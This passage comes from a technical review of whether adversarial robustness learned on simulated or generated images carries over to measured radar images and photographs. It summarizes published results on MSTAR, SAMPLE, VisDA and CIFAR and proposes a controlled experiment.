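Goodwin and colleagues left tests on MSTAR to future work. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024), a study of a new attack, used the MSTAR vehicle classes but only simulated images. It simulated the vehicles at one-degree steps in viewing direction, all from an elevation of 15 degrees, and used 70 percent of the images for training and the rest for testing. Most test images probably have a close neighbor in the training set, so the results are weak evidence of how an attack performs when the two sets differ.

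### Measured training and measured testing

Early work on measured images focused on noise. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, found that adversarial training improved performance by up to 10 percent when test conditions differed from training conditions. It also prevented accuracy losses of up to 40 percent from phase noise, an error in the recorded signal that degrades the image. These gains concern noise and changed conditions, so they do not measure robust accuracy at a stated ε.

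Majumder (2024), a co-author, explains in the slides *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* that the group perturbed finished MSTAR images but perturbed CVDome signals before forming images from them. MSTAR contains measured data, while CVDome contains simulated radar returns from civilian vehicles. Because the two datasets cover different vehicles, comparing their results would not isolate the effect of simulation.

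Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report accuracy under attack for five networks on MSTAR in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*. They used 2,747 measured images at an elevation of 17 degrees for training and 2,425 at 15 degrees for testing, a version of the standard test without the extra variants of the BMP-2 and T-72. They first trained each network normally, then fine-tuned a copy with ten-step PGD. They attacked both versions with five methods at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The table gives the result of whichever attack did the most damage.

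| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Robust, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training | Retention, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 98.9% | 26.3% | 98.2% | 83.5% | 85% |
| VGG, 11 layers | 98.3% | 5.9% | 97.9% | 81.9% | 84% |
| VGG, 16 layers | 99.0% | 7.1% | 99.0% | 79.3% | 80% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 99.1% | 6.6% | 99.1% | 85.3% | 86% |
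| ResNet, 101 layers | 97.1% | 27.4% | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73% |

At this budget, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and raised robust accuracy by between 44 and 79 points. The deepest network was the hardest to fool after ordinary training but the easiest after adversarial training. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning limited its robustness, because the result depends on the ordinarily trained network it starts from, and they warn that large networks overfit small radar datasets. The 2020 study had found that more complex networks gained more from adversarial training. Because these results are inconsistent, a test of robustness learned on simulated images should include more than one network design.

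The protection did not extend far beyond the training conditions. When Chen and colleagues raised the budget to 3/255, the adversarially trained networks failed almost completely. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the strongest attack left them with 51 to 62 percent accuracy.

The group repeated the work on OpenSARShip, a set of satellite radar images of bulk carriers, container ships and tankers. This task is harder, and clean accuracy after adversarial training was only 79 to 83 percent. Robust accuracy was 62 to 72 percent, but retention was 78 to 86 percent, similar to that for the vehicles.

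A larger budget is possible if the network is trained for it. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) wanted to fit robust radar recognizers onto small programmable chips, such as those on satellites. Before compressing the networks, they trained them with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and attacked them with twenty-step PGD at the same budget. They used MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images with five classes and only 500 training images.

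| Network | MSTAR clean | MSTAR robust | MSTAR retention | FUSAR-Ship clean | FUSAR-Ship robust | FUSAR-Ship retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 78% | 54.5% | 42.4% | 78% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 82% | 45.0% | 39.0% | 87% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 88% | 52.1% | 41.8% | 80% |

On MSTAR, Attn-CNN is 3 points more accurate than Two-Stream on clean images but 8 points less accurate under attack, so here too clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Clean accuracy is more than 40 points lower on the ships than on the vehicles, yet retention is unchanged for one network, higher for another and lower for the third. The group trained separate networks for each dataset, so the lower accuracy on ships does not come from moving a model to new data. The comparison shows that robust accuracy can be low mainly because the recognition task is hard.

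Robust accuracy on MSTAR is similar in the two studies even though one budget is eight times the other. The main reason is probably that each group trained its networks at the budget it tested. The budgets may also differ by less than a factor of eight in physical terms, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues used single-channel intensity images scaled from 0 to 1, whereas Chen and colleagues used two-channel images.

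A recognizer trained on simulated images would need a robust accuracy of about 75 to 84 percent at 8/255 to match the three networks in the table on MSTAR. The best simulation-trained systems have a clean accuracy of about 87 percent on MSTAR. If such a system kept the same share of its clean accuracy under attack as those networks, its robust accuracy would be between 68 and 77 percent. A much lower figure would suggest that training on simulated images weakens robustness more than it weakens recognition.

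This target is approximate because twenty-step PGD is a moderately strong attack, and the full AutoAttack set might lower the figures. The standard MSTAR test is also easy, as described earlier.

### Robustness to other changes, and robustness for the wrong reason

An opponent can also alter a radar image by adding false reflections, which a small pixel budget does not cover. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) used such reflections in adversarial training on measured MSTAR images and compared the result with PGD training. Training against a few false reflections also protected the network from attacks that used a different number. A simulator computes reflections directly, so resistance to false ones might carry over from simulated to measured images better than resistance to faint pixel changes.

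Chen and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each network's answer. The ordinary networks often relied on background and shadow, while the adversarially trained ones relied more on the target's strong reflections. This supports the hope that adversarial training makes a network rely on features a simulator can reproduce, but the group showed this shift only in networks trained on measured images.

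If a network relies mainly on the ground around a vehicle to classify it, an attack that distorts the vehicle may leave its answer unchanged, which makes the network look more robust than it is. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) calls this "negative robustness". Because the MSTAR vehicles probably all stood in one field, some of the robustness measured on MSTAR might disappear on other terrain.

### Perturbations that carry over from synthetic images

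Peng and colleagues studied whether an attacker with no measured images could fool a recognizer trained on such images. They trained eleven networks of different designs on the measured half of SAMPLE. They then computed perturbations using only the synthetic half, applied them to the measured images, and counted the errors.

At a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed from synthetic data fooled the networks on 42.5 percent of the measured images on average with the most successful method. The best result with perturbations computed from measured data was 79.5 percent. Each of the six attack methods lost between 41 and 52 percent of its success when synthetic data replaced measured data. Random noise caused errors on less than 0.2 percent of the images on average, so general fragility does not explain the attacks' success. Synthetic and measured images must share some of the directions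 in which a small change alters a network's classification.

The 42.5 percent is a minimum estimate of how much they share, because better methods have produced higher figures. Peng and colleagues raised the average to 58 percent with refinements that still used no measured data. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a further significant improvement over earlier methods in *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA*.

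The gap between 42.5 and 79.5 percent is also only part of the difference from a direct attack. When Peng and colleagues applied ordinary PGD directly to an 18-layer ResNet trained on measured images, it fooled the network on 99.6 percent of them. The same perturbations fooled the other ten networks on 51.9 percent of the images on average. Perturbations from a ResNet trained on synthetic images fooled the eleven networks on 25.0 percent. Attacking a different network trained on the same images therefore lowered the success rate by roughly 48 points, and replacing measured data with synthetic data lowered it by another 27.

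A developer who can test only in simulation could overestimate a recognizer's robustness. Perturbations computed from synthetic images fooled the measured-data ResNet on 19.9 percent of the images, which would suggest an accuracy of about 80 percent under attack. The direct attack at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0.4 percent.

The eleven networks had ordinary training, so the experiment does not test a defense. Peng and colleagues also attacked the networks on the 1,345 measured images used to train them, where clean accuracy was essentially 100 percent. Networks may be harder to fool on images they have already learned, so the results may understate how well the perturbations carry over.

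An earlier experiment avoided this problem. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022) computed a single perturbation from SARSIM, a set of simulated vehicle images that are not paired with measured ones, and applied it to every test image. At 16/255, it fooled eight MSTAR-trained networks on an average of 64.6 percent of 1,000 images outside their training set. All eight had classified these images correctly beforehand, so their average retention was 35.4 percent. On SAMPLE, Peng and colleagues found that single perturbations of this kind succeeded on only 26 to 28 percent of the images. Testing on images outside the training set may explain some of the difference, though the vehicles, viewing angles and simulators also differed.

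### What partial transfer implies

The transfer results are strong evidence that simulated and measured images share weaknesses. Without shared weaknesses, adversarial training on simulated images could protect a recognizer on measured ones only by accident. The results also suggest that these weaknesses lie in the vehicle itself. Peng and colleagues found that adding speckle or blur to the synthetic images had little effect on how well perturbations transferred, and concluded that the vehicle's electromagnetic structure matters most.

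Partial transfer helps an attacker more than a defender, because a single successful perturbation within the budget is enough for an attack. Even if adversarial training on simulated images removed every weakness they share with measured images, weaknesses specific to measured images would remain, and an attacker with full access to the network could look for them. Robust accuracy might then be high against perturbations computed in simulation but close to zero against perturbations computed directly on the measured images.

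A network trained on synthetic images can evidently learn to recognize measured vehicles much better without its weaknesses becoming more like those of a network trained on measured images. Peng and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on synthetic images in several ways, then compared each version's accuracy on clean measured images with the success rate of its perturbations against networks trained on measured images. Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 24 points but lowered the perturbations' success rate from 25.0 to 17.6 percent. The version with the lowest accuracy, 46.8 percent, had the most successful perturbations, at 45.2 percent.

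### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published results for a radar recognizer adversarially trained on synthetic images and then attacked directly on measured ones. Groups that train on synthetic images mostly want better clean accuracy, and groups that study attacks usually train on measured images, which are available for the few vehicles in MSTAR.

The experiment needs no new data. Researchers could train a network on the synthetic images of the usual SAMPLE split, then apply the same attack to the 539 measured test images and their synthetic counterparts. The training images also have measured counterparts, so a second network could be trained on measured images of the same vehicles at the same angles.

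Five kinds of training would separate the main explanations:

| Training images | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Ordinary | Baseline for clean accuracy and for robustness without a defense |
| Synthetic | Gaussian noise | Check whether strong noise alone gives robustness |
| Synthetic | PGD adversarial training | Main test |
| Synthetic | PGD with randomized ground brightness | Raise clean accuracy on measured images, so that a low ceiling does not hide the result |
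| Measured | PGD adversarial training | Estimate the robustness achievable on these vehicles |

An 18-layer ResNet and AConvNet would be sensible networks to test, because both have published results on SAMPLE and, under attack, on MSTAR. Accuracy on SAMPLE varies by 6 to 12 points between runs, so each configuration needs at least 20 runs, which is feasible with so few training images. The experimenters should choose the noise level, the number of training passes and every other setting using only synthetic images, as a developer without measured data would have to.

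### Budgets and attacks

Training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would match the earlier SAMPLE work on clean accuracy. Test budgets should run from 1/255 to 16/255, which covers those used by Chen, Wickramasinghe, Peng and their colleagues. The main result should come from tests at the training budget, because the MSTAR networks trained at 1/255 had lost nearly all their protection at 3/255. Tests at larger budgets would then show whether protection is lost at smaller budgets on measured images than on synthetic ones.

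Both images in a pair need the same fixed conversion from echo strength to pixel value. If the software instead stretched each image to fill the range 0 to 1, one very bright reflection would darken everything else in that image. The same ε would then allow a larger physical change in that image than in its partner.

The evaluator should have full access to each network and use AutoAttack, along with a long PGD attack from several random starting points, and take the worst result for each image. Three checks would help to show that the attacks are strong enough, and the evaluator should run them separately on synthetic and measured images:

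- More PGD steps should barely lower the accuracy further.
- A very large budget should bring the accuracy down to zero.
- Perturbations borrowed from another network should not succeed where the direct attack fails.

To connect the experiment to the transfer studies, the evaluator could also compute a perturbation for a synthetic image, add it to the paired measured image, and give the result to the same network. In the work of Peng and colleagues, perturbations had to transfer to both different images and different networks. Here the network stays the same, so any drop in the attack's success comes from the change of images. If these perturbations did almost as much damage as a direct attack on the measured images, developers could learn a good deal about robustness on measured data from simulation alone.

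### Controls

Random noise with the same budget as the attack should cause almost no errors, as it did for Peng and colleagues. If it caused many, the network would be failing for reasons unrelated to an attacker.

An evaluator can detect the false robustness that *SRAW-Attack* describes by covering the vehicle and its shadow and checking how often the network still classifies the image correctly. The synthetic ground in SAMPLE follows the same random model for every vehicle, so it should hold few clues to the class, but measured ground may hold more. The network trained on measured images could therefore look more robust than it is, which would make the network trained on synthetic images look worse by comparison.

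The simulated vehicles in SAMPLE closely match the measured ones, which led Camus and colleagues to call the dataset "flawed". Tests on SAMPLE also need a control for this match. Repeating the attack on measured images without the artificial centering, and on the other BMP-2 and T-72 variants in MSTAR, would show how much of any robustness depends on it. If robustness failed to carry over even with SAMPLE's matched vehicles, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over with 3D models from the internet.

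### The four numbers and their uncertainty

For every configuration, the evaluator should report clean and robust accuracy on both the synthetic and the measured test images. The evaluator should also report these results for each vehicle, because an average could hide vehicles with hardly any protection. In the 2022 study, the single perturbation pushed most predictions toward a few classes, and images that already belonged to those classes kept their labels.

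Retention covers only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. Among measured images, these may be mainly the easiest vehicles and angles, so retention could look better on measured images because the hard cases have dropped out. Calculating retention a second time, using only pairs in which the network recognizes both the simulated and the measured image, addresses this problem. Any remaining difference is then between images of the same vehicles seen from the same directions.

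Pairing also makes the estimate of the robust drop more precise. Suppose that robust accuracy is 50 percent on synthetic images and 40 percent on measured ones. With two unrelated sets of 539 images, the uncertainty on the 10-point drop would be about 6 points either way. Now suppose that in 15 percent of pairs only the synthetic image survives the attack, and in 5 percent only the measured one does. The pairs in which both images survive or both fail don't contribute to the drop, and its standard error is

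√[(0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 539] ≈ 0.019

which gives an uncertainty of just under 4 points. The true figure would be somewhat larger, because images of one vehicle from neighboring angles are not independent. Resampling whole blocks of neighboring angles would allow for this. Repeated training runs would reduce the variation that comes from training, but not the error that comes from having only 539 pairs.

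Finally, the evaluator should also attack the measured-data network on synthetic images. If both networks lose the same amount of robustness on the other type of image, the likely cause is the change of image type in general. If the synthetic-trained network loses much more, that would suggest the simulated training images lack something, and better simulation might recover some of the robustness.

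## Rendered and generated training images tested on photographs under attack

Wang and colleagues, who proved the bound on adversarial loss discussed earlier, made the measurement for photographs that is missing for radar. They adversarially trained networks on computer-made images and attacked them directly on photographs. On everyday objects, the networks recognized so few photographs without an attack that an attack could lower their accuracy only a little. On digits, they recognized most of the photographs without an attack but far fewer under attack.

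### Everyday objects: VisDA-2017

VisDA-2017 is a public dataset for studying transfer from renderings to photographs. It has 152,397 renderings of 3D models and 55,388 photographs cropped from Microsoft's COCO collection. Both sets cover the same twelve classes, including cars, trains, horses and plants.

Wang and colleagues used a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained it against five-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and tested it with AutoAttack at the same budget. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its altered copy. They ran both methods in both directions.

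| Training images | Test images | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings | Photographs | Adversarial training | 19.0% | 17.2% | 91% |
| Renderings | Photographs | TRADES | 18.6% | 16.4% | 88% |
| Photographs | Renderings | Adversarial training | 53.5% | 39.8% | 74% |
| Photographs | Renderings | TRADES | 54.4% | 41.3% | 76% |

The networks trained on renderings misclassified four photographs in five before any attack, so their 91 percent retention, though higher than that of the networks trained on photographs, describes only the remaining fifth. Even those correct answers may not reflect real recognition. Cars make up 10,401 of the 55,388 photographs, or 18.8 percent, so a network that labeled every photograph a car would have almost the same clean accuracy and a retention of 100 percent. The attack changed some of the rendering-trained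 networks' correct answers, so they did not label every photograph a car, but they may have come close. Accuracy for each class would show whether they did.

The networks failed even though photographs had been used in developing them. Wang and colleagues call these networks "source-only", but every network started from a version trained on labeled renderings and unlabeled photographs. The group also used a small set of labeled photographs to choose the training settings. A network trained in the same way as the starting version, with no defense, classified 67.4 percent of the photographs correctly. Adversarial training on renderings seems to have lowered clean accuracy on photographs by about 48 points. In the other direction, from photographs to renderings, the drop was about 25 points.

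One explanation is that the network overwrote features it had learned from photographs, since nothing in the new training rewarded keeping them. The comparison does not include a network given the same further training on renderings without attacks, so it is hard to separate the damage caused by the attacks from the damage caused by the renderings.

### How far each accuracy fell

To calculate the clean and robust drops for the rendering-trained network, we would also need its accuracy on renderings. Wang and colleagues report this only as an average with the photograph-trained network's accuracy on photographs.

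The average still puts a lower limit on the drop in clean accuracy for TRADES. The two TRADES networks averaged 72.2 percent clean accuracy on their own domains. Even if the photograph-trained network had scored 100 percent, the rendering-trained network would have had to classify at least 44.4 percent of renderings correctly, so its clean accuracy fell by at least 26 points on photographs. The same reasoning gives no useful limit on the drop in robust accuracy.

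Wang and colleagues report both accuracies averaged over both directions, and they report averages for three other datasets too. The digits dataset has five sources, including handwriting and photographs of house numbers. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and PACS has seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table covers ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under 20-step PGD, and each arrow points from the training domain to the new one.

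| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Proportional fall | Robust accuracy | Proportional fall | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (20 pairs) | 96.7% → 71.5% | 26% | 90.4% → 62.0% | 31% | 93% → 87% |
| Office-Home (12 pairs) | 68.9% → 49.7% | 28% | 47.1% → 31.2% | 34% | 68% → 63% |
| PACS (12 pairs) | 82.9% → 65.7% | 21% | 64.6% → 48.2% | 25% | 78% → 73% |
| VisDA (2 pairs) | 60.7% → 36.2% | 40% | 47.8% → 29.8% | 38% | 79% → 82% |

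Robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy on three of the four datasets, but by more percentage points only on the digits. The pattern was nearly the same with TRADES, though the two proportional falls on VisDA were almost equal.

VisDA is the exception, probably because the rendering-trained network's high retention raises the average on the new domain. The VisDA averages on the training domain are also uncertain, with a standard error of 6 points for clean accuracy.

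The extra loss of robustness was modest on the other three datasets, where retention fell by 5 to 7 points on average. Most of the lost robust accuracy therefore came from misclassifying the new images even without an attack. However, most of these pairs do not involve simulation, and the results vary widely between them.

### Digits drawn by a program

One pair of digit sets is much closer to the question. The training images are 33,075 digits that a program drew on random backgrounds, and the test images are photographs of house numbers from Street View House Numbers (SVHN). The program used no 3D model or camera model, so the training images are simpler than the simulated images used for vehicles. Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the drawn digits, again at 2/255.

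The adversarially trained network classified 79.0 percent of the photographs correctly without an attack and 48.4 percent under AutoAttack, so it kept 61 percent of its accuracy. In the reverse direction, a network trained on the photographs scored 94.8 percent on the drawn digits and 90.4 percent under attack.

We can estimate the missing numbers from the reverse result. A network trained on drawn digits should do at least as well on drawn digits as one trained on photographs. If so, its clean accuracy was at least 16 points lower on photographs than on drawn digits, and its robust accuracy was at least 42 points lower. Retention would have dropped from about 95 percent to 61 percent.

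Some of that fall may come from the photographs themselves, because a blurred house number is harder to read than a drawn digit and may also be easier to attack. To separate this effect from that of training on drawn digits, we can look at a network adversarially trained on the photographs, using labels guessed by another network instead of the true ones. It reached 84.6 percent clean accuracy and 69.9 percent robust accuracy. The network trained on drawn digits was 6 points worse than this on clean photographs and 21 points worse under attack.

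This is the clearest case in which robustness learned on computer-made images carried over less well than recognition did. A developer who measured only clean accuracy on photographs would have judged the transfer fairly successful. The 20-step PGD attack was strong enough for a meaningful comparison, since replacing it with AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than a point.

The gap may be a different size for vehicles. The images here are only 32 by 32 pixels, the attack budget is small, and the drawn images were not matched to particular photographs. A simulator built for a known sensor might do better. But the shape of a foreign vehicle, unlike that of a digit, is often not fully known.

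### Traffic signs from 43 pictograms

Traffic signs can be modelled accurately because the authorities publish their designs. In *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard (2020) trained a network on one clean pictogram of each of 43 German signs and tested it on 12,630 images of real signs. The network classified 95.9 percent correctly, compared with 98.8 percent for people.

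The training procedure combines adversarial training with deliberately awkward backgrounds:

1. Draw a pictogram in a random pose and paste it onto a background.
2. Use PGD to alter the picture so that the network's loss rises, with separate budgets for the sign and the background.
3. Train the network on the altered picture.
4. Use that picture as the background for a different sign, or sometimes start again with a random background.

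If the network learned to associate something in the last picture with a stop sign, step 4 places that feature behind a sign with another meaning, so the network has to stop relying on it.

Jin and Rinard tested the parts of their method separately. With random backgrounds, the network scored 72.1 percent on real signs without PGD and 86.4 percent with it. Reusing earlier pictures as backgrounds, without PGD, gave 87.3 percent, and the full method gave 95.9 percent. On two handwriting tasks, adding PGD to random backgrounds raised clean accuracy by 1.4 and 21 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

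Varied, unrealistic backgrounds were more useful here than realistic scenes. A network trained on 100,000 synthetic signs with realistic backgrounds of trees, roads and sky scored lower on the real signs, at 79.2 percent.

These gains are in clean accuracy. Jin and Rinard justify the PGD step by assuming that every real image lies within some distance ε of an image their program can make. A network that withstands changes of size ε would then classify the real image correctly. As with the inequality discussed earlier, robustness used to cover the difference between generated and real images is not available against an attacker.

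They ran a PGD attack, but on synthetic pictures. It altered only the background around the sign, with budgets from zero to unlimited. At the largest budgets, only the full method kept a usable accuracy. A network of the same design, trained on real signs and about 98 percent accurate on them, fell to zero.

That comparison favors the pictogram-trained network, which was tested on the kind of image it had trained on. The other network had trained on photographs and was already less accurate on pictograms before the attack. The result is still a useful warning that high accuracy on real images can depend on the background. But it doesn't measure robust accuracy on real signs, because nobody altered the photographs. The background test also doesn't cover attacks that change the sign itself.

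### Images from a generator that has seen photographs

A generative model learns from photographs, so a classifier trained on its images benefits indirectly from real data. Generated images are in one respect an easier test of transfer than rendered ones, because their textures, lighting and backgrounds all derive from photographs.

Even so, *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) found that classifiers trained on generated images were much easier to attack than those trained on real images. The study compared published models, none of them adversarially trained, on ImageNet photographs under 20-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The generated training images came from large text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion.

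| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 1.2 million real | 80.1% | 16.7% | 21% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 1.3% | 3% |
| Vision transformer | 1.2 million real | 76.8% | 20.5% | 27% |
| Vision transformer | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.1% | 10% |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3% | 6.3% | 9% |
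| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 2.0% | 4% |

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions. In all three pairs, the model trained on generated images had lower clean accuracy and kept a smaller share of its correct answers under attack.

Lower clean accuracy does not explain the whole difference in robustness, though less accurate models may have smaller margins whatever they trained on. In a second set of CLIP models, one trained on 64 million real images and another on 371 million generated ones, and both had a clean accuracy of 55 percent. Under FGSM, the model trained on real images kept 9 percent of its correct answers and the other kept 4 percent.

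Another model, SynCLR, learned its features from 600 million generated images without labels. Singh and colleagues then trained a final layer on real ImageNet photographs. SynCLR reached 80.5 percent clean accuracy, compared with 76.7 percent for MoCo v3, a similar model that learned its features from real images. Under PGD, however, SynCLR's accuracy fell to 6.2 percent, below MoCo v3's 9.1 percent.

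The PGD figures are probably too high for at least some models. MAE, a model trained on real images, scored 0.7 percent under FGSM and 1.3 percent under PGD. An iterated attack with good settings should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the PGD settings were not the strongest available for that model. Stronger settings are unlikely to reverse the gaps in the table, which are large, but AutoAttack would give more reliable numbers.

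Singh and colleagues also tested two properties that people often associate with robustness. Models trained on generated images tended to rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture. The vision transformer trained on generated images was also less affected by a change of background than the one trained on real images. People hope for similar behavior from radar recognizers, which would rely on a vehicle's outline instead of the ground. Under attack, however, the transformer trained on generated images kept less than half as large a share of its correct answers as the one trained on real images.

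Adding more generated images helped only a little. When the vision transformer's training set grew from 1 million to 16 million images, clean accuracy rose from 44 to 51 percent and retention under FGSM rose from 14 to 17 percent. Using fuller descriptions to generate the images raised clean accuracy to 60 percent but left retention at 17 percent. Mixing in real images did more. A CLIP model trained on a mix of 371 million real and generated images matched one trained on 371 million real images in clean accuracy (66 percent) and retention (12 percent).

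None of these models were adversarially trained, so the results show a weakness that defenses would have to overcome. They don't measure how much robustness adversarial training on generated images would give.

### Adversarial training on generated images

Sehwag and colleagues took one million images from each of seven generative models, adversarially trained an 18-layer ResNet on each set, and attacked it on the real CIFAR-10 test photographs. For comparison, they trained the same network on the 50,000 real training images. Results with the generated images ranged from poor to better than those with real images.

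| Source of training images | Robust accuracy on photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 48.7% | – |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 53.1% | 3.17 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 |

Robustness learned entirely on images from a diffusion model carried over to photographs, and the network outperformed the one trained on real images. But it had twenty times as many training images, and adversarial training benefits from large amounts of data. The diffusion model had also learned from CIFAR-10's own photographs. A vehicle developer in the same position would already have the measured vehicle images that simulation is supposed to replace.

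This also helps reconcile the result with that of Singh and colleagues. They used general-purpose text-to-image generators that had not been fitted to ImageNet, whereas the images that worked for Sehwag and colleagues came from a model trained to reproduce the distribution of the test photographs.

The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of realism that compares the statistics of a network's features for generated and real images (lower is better). FID would have been a poor guide to robust accuracy here. StyleGAN had the best FID, but its images gave 8 points less robust accuracy than those from the diffusion model. DiffBigGAN had a much better FID than E2GAN, but its images gave 7 points less robust accuracy than E2GAN's.

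The measure described earlier, how well a network can tell generated from real images while an attacker alters both, did rank all seven generators correctly. The ranking depended on whether the differences between the two kinds of image survived small perturbations. This suggests a similar test for simulators. A simulated radar image can look convincing and still differ from a measured one in ways that an attack within the budget cannot hide, and those differences may matter more for robustness than the ones a viewer notices. However, seven generators and one photograph collection are limited evidence for a general rule. The ranking also covers only robust accuracy, so it does not separate poorer recognition of images from weaker resistance to attack.

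Sehwag and colleagues obtained larger gains by adding generated images to real ones. Each training batch contained equal numbers of each, and the real images received 40 percent of the weight in the loss. The table gives results for three photograph datasets when the added images came from a diffusion model.

| Test photographs | Budget (ℓ∞) | Real images only: clean / robust | With generated images: clean / robust |
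|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.9% / 53.1% | 87.0% / 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 58.4% / 27.8% | 65.9% / 31.2% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 2/255 | 54.8% / 28.1% | 55.1% / 28.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the added images raised retention from 63 to 70 percent, so the network resisted attacks better as well as recognizing more photographs. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher than the 59.5 percent reached by an earlier method that used extra real photographs. With images from StyleGAN, robust accuracy fell slightly, to 52.5 percent. The gain on ImageNet was only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came from better recognition, as clean accuracy rose by 7.5 points and retention barely changed.

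For vehicles, this approach would suit a developer who has some measured images and wants more. It is less useful to a developer who has none, because a generator has to be trained on a sensor's images to learn how they look.

### Does robustness on the original images predict robustness on new ones?

A developer with no measured images could still use simulated tests to choose between models if robustness on simulated images reliably predicted robustness on measured ones, even if robustness fell for every model. Such a relationship exists among photographs. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 706 models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found an "almost perfect" linear trend between robust accuracy on the original test images and robust accuracy on shifted ones. The benchmark covers 23 changes in the images and six changes in the type of attack. The models varied in design,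 training method and data augmentation, so the trend is not limited to one kind of network.

A linear relationship can be close even when models lose much of their robustness after the change. If every model lost half of its robust accuracy, the points would still fall on a straight line. Li and colleagues predicted from their trend that existing methods were unlikely to achieve high robustness on shifted images, and they verified the prediction.

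Clean accuracy often follows a line as well, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) explains when to expect one, using a simple model in which the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. If a linear classifier's margins have mean m and standard deviation s, its clean accuracy depends only on m/s. If the new images vary more than the original ones, but in the same proportion in every direction, the standard deviation grows by the same factor k for every classifier, so m/s becomes m/(ks). If we convert each accuracy back to its value of m/s and plot the new values against the old, all the classifiers fall on one line with slope 1/k.

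The same reasoning applies to robust accuracy. An attack within a fixed budget reduces every margin by an amount a that depends on the classifier's weights but not on the images. Robust accuracy therefore depends on (m − a)/s before the change and (m − a)/(ks) after it. The points fall on the same line as those for clean accuracy, which is one possible explanation for the trend Li and colleagues found.

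The linear relationship no longer holds if the change affects some classifiers more than others. In the Gaussian model, adding equal random noise in every direction is enough to break it. Classifiers that depend on directions in which the original images hardly varied suffer most, because the noise is large relative to that variation. On CIFAR-10, *Accuracy on the Line* found a much closer relationship when the added noise matched the natural variation of the images than when it was equal in all directions.

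This matters for radar because simulated and measured images often differ in their noise and speckle. On SAMPLE, adding noise to the training images helped some networks far more than others, and their robust accuracy may also be hard to predict.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) even reports cases where models that did better on the original data did worse on the new data. With a simulator, this could happen if the models that scored best on simulated images did so by learning the simulator's errors, such as a misplaced gun. Ranking models by simulated robustness would then favor the wrong ones. A developer would have to attack several models on at least some measured images to find out which pattern holds for a particular simulator and sensor.

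## Adversarial training with unlabelled real images

A network trained only on simulated images is never trained against attacks on real ones. If real images are available, even without labels, training can include attacks on them. In the VisDA tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised robust accuracy on photographs from 17.2 percent with source-only training to 57.5 percent. The network still learned what the classes look like from the renderings, but most of its robustness came from training on the photographs.

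An ordinary attack needs the correct label to find changes that raise the loss, but unlabelled images don't have one. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the label.

### Adaptation without a defense

The standard method of unsupervised domain adaptation is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. One classifier uses them to predict the object's class, and a second uses them to predict whether the image is a rendering or a photograph. The feature extractor is trained to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate, so that renderings and photographs end up with similar features. The word "adversarial" refers to the opposing training goals of the feature extractor and the second classifier, and the method does not alter any images.

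After training on labeled renderings and unlabeled photographs from VisDA, DANN classified 67.4 percent of photographs correctly, but none under AutoAttack at 2/255. DANN also had almost no robustness in the labeled domain, so failed transfer does not explain this result. Averaged over both directions (renderings to photographs and the reverse), its accuracy on test images from the labeled domain was 88.0 percent without an attack and 1.9 percent under PGD.

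Other adaptation methods are just as vulnerable to attack. Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested DANN and four alternatives on VisDA. Clean accuracy on photographs ranged from 62 to 74 percent, but none of the five exceeded 4.1 percent under 20-step PGD at 3/255. Matching the features of unaltered images does not limit how far those features move when an attacker slightly alters a photograph.

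### Why attacking the renderings is not enough

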